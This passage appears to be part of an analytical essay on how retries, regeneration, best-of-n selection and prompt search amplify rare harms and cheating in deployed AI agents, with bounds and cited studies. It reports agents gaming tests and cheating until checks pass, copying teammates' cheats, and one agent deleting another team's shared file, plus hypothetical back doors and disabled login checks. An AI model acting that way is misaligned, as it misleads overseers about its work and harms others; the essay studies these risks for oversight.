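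The same classifier supplied the labels and graded the results, so the improvement may be less complete than it looks. If the classifier misses some kind of insult, the labels won't discourage it and the grades won't reflect it.

### Looking for a one-in-a-million harm

Only the experiment on labels measured a harm directly, and that harm, offensive language, is common on the internet. The other experiments measured lost quality. The table shows how many one-in-a-million events would be expected, before any selection, among the outputs that some of the experiments examined.

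| Experiment | Outputs examined | Expected one-in-a-million events |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 4,096 per model | 0.004 |
| Carey | 5,116 human games | 0.005 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 1.05 million | 1 |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 10.1 million | 10 |

The largest of these collections could in principle be used to test the bound of nδ. If one response in a million were harmful, best-of-12,600 would in the worst case return about ten harmful responses across the 800 prompts, or 1.3%. But the researchers scored the responses only for quality, and a small model answering ordinary prompts has little opportunity to do serious damage. For a catastrophe with a base rate of one in a billion, the expected number of examples among the 10.1 million responses is 0.01.

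The experiments also start from different models. Carey's networks copied human players, Mixtral and the models trained without labels copied human text, and Gao and colleagues' model had been fine-tuned on human demonstrations. These models are reasonable stand-ins for an imitator. Aouad and colleagues drew their answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Any harm rate measured in their experiment would describe selection from that model, whose own harm rates may already differ from people's.

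Researchers could test the bounds without waiting for real harm by planting a harmless quirk, such as an odd variable name, in one of every 10,000 training programs and counting how often it appears before and after selection. If the quirk occurs only in programs with very high scores, best-of-1,000 should raise its frequency to almost 10%. The count before selection would show whether the imitator had learned the right rate. Researchers could also fine-tune a model on the selected programs and count again to see whether it stays within the bound.

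## Deployed systems: retries, regeneration and prompt search

Few products have a setting for n, the number of samples to choose from, but a chatbot user who keeps asking until an answer looks right is still choosing one sample from several. So is a coding agent that tries again whenever the tests fail. These steps are often combined, so the final answer may have been selected from far more candidates than anyone counted.

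### Where selection happens

Users do some of the selecting themselves. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users repeated a request without adding anything in 4.77% of messages, and asked again with a correction or clarification in 26.51%. These corrected requests were nearly as common as requests that opened a conversation, and after the fifth turn they made up 83% of messages. The figures cover only messages, so they leave out users who pressed a "regenerate" button instead.

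People who make pictures and designs retry even more. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that chat users of a creative assistant reformulated their requests at a rate of 44.4%, compared with 33.1% for people who searched a gallery. Most of the chat users wanted to change something the assistant had made, such as making a font bolder, while the gallery users were looking for better search results.

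*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls generating many solutions and keeping one "a standard way" to raise agents' accuracy. The solution is chosen by unit tests, a majority vote, another language model or a reward model. AI companies also do this when they measure their own models. The notes to *What I learned from cheating clankers*, a podcast episode by Wilson (2026), cite Anthropic's launch page for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "parallel selection" in coding tests.

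Developers also select prompts by writing several, running each on a set of test questions and keeping the one with the highest score. Some of that score is luck. If 20 prompts each get half of all questions right, the best will score about 53% on a test of 1,000 questions, and the extra three points will disappear once the product is in use.

Automated research systems also select which results to publish. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both choose which experiments to report using an internal reward based on test-set results. The reward favours experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak. Readers of the finished paper see the selected experiment but can't tell how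 many others it was chosen over.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the company has 20 prompts for its programmer's imitator. It generates five answers for each prompt, and the agent gets up to ten attempts at passing the tests for each answer. The delivered program is therefore selected from up to 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 candidates. If each candidate's risk of a back door is at most δ, then by the best-of-n bound, the delivered program's risk is at most 1,000δ. If δ is one in a million, up to one in 1,000 delivered programs could have a back door.

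Agents often generate fewer candidates than the maximum because they stop when the tests pass. If every attempt is a fresh draw, the average number of attempts can replace the maximum in the bound. This works because an attempt can do harm only if it takes place, and whether it takes place depends only on earlier attempts. If each attempt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm and the average job uses 60 of its 1,000 possible candidates, the bound is 60 in a million.

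Choosing among 20 prompts doesn't always multiply the bound by 20, either. If the company picks a prompt on practice tasks and then uses it for new work, it selects only among that prompt's 50 candidates. If every prompt has a harm rate of at most δ, so does the chosen one, however it was chosen, and the bound is 50δ. But the company may know only that the harm rate averages δ across the prompts. One prompt could then have a rate of 20δ and the others zero, and the company might pick that one because it did best on the practice tasks. The bound would then be 1,000δ again.

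Both calculations require a checkable list of prompts, written in advance. An adaptive prompt optimizer, usually a language model, has no such list because it writes new prompts based on how earlier ones scored, tests them and repeats. Even with this adaptation, 1,000 candidates would carry a total risk of at most 1,000δ if every prompt the optimizer could write met the bound. But nobody can check prompts that don't exist yet, and base rates put no useful limit on what a single new prompt does.

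*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used the language model Grok-3 to reword harmful queries without changing their meaning, and found that this could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Harm rates measured on one set of prompts may therefore be poor predictors of the rates for reworded versions.

For example, suppose the optimizer finds that adding "do whatever it takes to make the tests pass" to the prompt raises the pass rate. With the company's original prompts, one program in a million switches off the login checks, but with the new prompt, one in 100 does. A single draw is now 10,000 times as likely to be harmful, and the chance that at least one of 50 draws is harmful is about 39%. If switching off the checks helps a program pass, the optimizer is more likely to keep the prompt. The harm rate can also rise gradually.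 If it doubles in each of ten rounds of prompt rewriting, it ends up 1,024 times as high, much as the effects of retraining on accepted outputs compound over rounds.

The company could let the optimizer finish, freeze the winning prompt and measure its harm rate on new tasks. That would restore the bound for the frozen prompt, but the company would need about three million outputs, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

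### Retrying until the check passes

A cheat is especially likely to survive retries, because passing the check is its whole purpose. Suppose each attempt honestly succeeds with probability s and cheats with probability c, every cheat passes the check, and all other attempts fail. Since retrying until a pass is the same as conditioning on one, the share of accepted work that is cheating is

c/(s + c).

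Retrying changes how many jobs end in a pass, but not this share. Iyengar proves more generally that the share of correct work among accepted work never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however many samples the system draws. The version with cheats is also the worst case of the δ/p bound, with harm rate δ = c and acceptance probability p = s + c.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides realistic values of c. The security company launched it in December 2026, and it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, a figure that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives.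 The table uses five of the tracker's rates as values of c in the formula.

| Model | Cheating rate c | Cheats in accepted work, s = 30% | s = 10% | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3% | 7% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 12% | 29% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 21% | 44% | 89% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 68% | 86% | 98% |

On hard tasks, even the model that cheats least would produce cheats in almost half of its accepted work.

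These percentages illustrate the formula and don't predict how the models behave on coding jobs. Gray Swan's scenarios differ from a task with a test to pass. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using, which counts as cheating but isn't a way to get past a unit test. An agent may also cheat more often on tasks it can't solve, in which case the last column is too optimistic. The rates themselves are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, the share of cheats at s = 30% runs from 4% to 21%.

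Using an average success rate for s can greatly understate how much of the accepted work is cheating. Suppose c is 4.1% on every task, but the agent honestly solves half of the tasks 59% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The average is 30%, for which the formula gives 12%. With unlimited retries, though, cheats make up 6% of the accepted work on the easy tasks and 80% on the hard ones, or 43% overall. Success rates on real tasks vary this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the model's success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128.

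Later attempts are therefore riskier than earlier ones. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent has usually finished the easy tasks after a few tries, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard.

| Attempt | Cheats among the work accepted on that attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 5 | 64% |

If a cheat costs the company as much as an honest success is worth, it should stop after the fourth attempt.

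Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024) found the same pattern with real code. They sampled solutions to short programming tasks, kept the ones that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and checked those against a much larger hidden set of tests. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed the ordinary tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a right one, the best number for some weak models was zero.

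Weaker models also got more wrong programs past the ordinary tests. A model with s = 1% and c = 4.1% can be right in at most 20% of its accepted programs, so a model that is right 25% of the time on its first try beats it at any budget. Most of the failures in this experiment were probably ordinary bugs rather than deliberate cheats, but both count the same in the formula.

### Attempts that learn from earlier attempts

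The formula assumes each attempt starts afresh, but many agents can read what they or their teammates tried before. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the shared record of submissions was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

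The results on rejected cheats are more relevant to retries, since an agent retries only after a rejection. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a new task with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted, and 32% for agents whose earlier record had also been empty. A check that catches a cheat but leaves it in the record may therefore raise c for the next attempt.

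Agents don't always copy a test hack that is already in a project. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the project in 200 independent runs. No run copied or removed the hack, so the true copying rate for that project is probably below 1.5%. Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's results to the rules for accepting work. Vaid's agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, and the same is true for an agent that retries until its tests pass. A company could start every attempt from a clean copy of the project, but the agent would then lose whatever it had learned from its honest mistakes.

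### Checks that cheats can't pass

If no cheat can pass the check, c drops out of the formula and all accepted work is honest, however small s is. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of proof checkers, which are programs that verify mathematical proofs. They don't accept wrong proofs, and if they fail to accept a correct one, the system can generate more. Unit tests give less assurance, since, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes, they treat a program as a black box and are less comprehensive than proof checkers.

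The proof has to establish the right statement. Suppose the company asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The agent must not be able to edit the statement or the checker, or it could cheat by changing them.

A perfect check eliminates the harm from cheating, but keeping only the programs that pass is still a form of selection. If one program in 100 comes with a valid proof, this selection can make any harm that the proved statement doesn't rule out up to 100 times as common. For example, a program proved to sort a list correctly may also send a copy of the list to a stranger.

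Imperfect checks help more when they catch more cheats. At c = 4.1% and s = 1%, catching 90% of cheats lowers their share of accepted work from 80% to 29%, and catching 99% lowers it to 4%. Adding more judges of the same kind may not achieve this. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. If each judge has an 80% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of nine independent judges has a 98% chance of accepting it. Adding judges also raises the acceptance rate for correct answers, so it reduces accuracy in the long run only if it raises the rate for wrong answers by a larger factor. This happened with Iyengar's judges on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

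### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company would like to know before release how often its product will do something terrible. If it knew the rate, the rest would be simple, because the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the probability of failure per query, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. But tests are usually too small to reveal the rate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a failure with probability ε is absent from m tests and then appears at least once in N uses:

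(1 − ε)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ).

For a failure rate of one in a million, 10,000 tests and a billion uses, this is 99%.

Testing the model without its retries and prompt search makes failures in the deployed product harder to anticipate. If a single sample fails one time in a million, selecting from 1,000 candidates could at worst raise the failure rate to one in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 tests of the complete product would miss the failure only about once in 22,000 times, while 10,000 tests of single samples would probably miss it. Each test of the complete product may use up to 1,000 samples, but it measures the failure rate that users will experience.

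In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from small tests. For each query, they estimate how often the model would show the unwanted behaviour if it answered repeatedly. They then look at how the highest of these rates grows with the number of queries. With invented numbers, if the highest rate is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 and one in 10,000 among 10,000, the trend reaches one in 10 at ten million queries. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the tests, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

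*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that this method is suited to anticipating when rare failures will appear at scale, but that estimating the precise probability of a particular event requires other techniques. Its forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. A prompt optimizer breaks this assumption by searching for unusual prompts, so the forecasts may greatly underestimate failures in a product that uses one.

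OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, running a new model on realistic traffic before release and counting its mistakes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and model release. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because the correlation would be the same if every prediction were ten times too low. Some behaviours are also so much more common than others that ranking them correctly raises the correlation considerably. Reusing the previous model's rates did about as well overall. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that the simulation loses resolution once events are rare enough, and selection matters most for these events.

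Other work aims to produce examples of a rare behaviour rather than estimate its rate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for sampling a model's outputs conditional on their showing an unwanted behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples by rejection sampling and fine-tuning the model on them. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, rejection sampling takes about a million draws per example.

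If the company had 100 typical back-doored programs, it could run its tests on them to learn how often such programs pass, and so whether selection makes back doors more or less common.

### What the discarded attempts would reveal

Most of the numbers in these calculations come from discarded attempts. Suppose the company delivers 1,000 programs and logs 30,000 attempts. The acceptance rate is one in 30, so if the attempts were independent, selection can have made a harm at most 30 times as common. Suppose the log also contains 600 cheats that the check caught. If the check catches 95% of cheats, about 32 more got past it, so about 3% of the delivered programs are cheats. A company that kept only the 1,000 accepted programs could not make either estimate.

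Public data on deployed agents don't include the total number of attempts, so they can't be used to estimate c. For example, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Of these reports, 45 involve tampering with tests and 87 involve faking a metric.

Old logs can still be useful. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in transcripts of AI evaluations that it had collected for other purposes, though it warns that its review tool may have missed some cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise describes its counts from an automated monitor as lower bounds.

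Logs also make it easier to audit automated research. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether a project had a flaw such as selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit logs and code.

Finding a cheat in a long log is difficult, however. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes Meta's HackBench, which contains 169 logs of research agents that cheated, including 128 with cheats that the researchers inserted. The logs average 264 commands, and typically only one is the cheat. Claude Opus 5 was the best at locating the cheating commands, scoring 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Even when no monitor can find the cheats reliably, a complete log shows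 how many candidates each delivered program was selected from. This number sets an upper limit on how much selecting among independent attempts can have raised the rate of harm.
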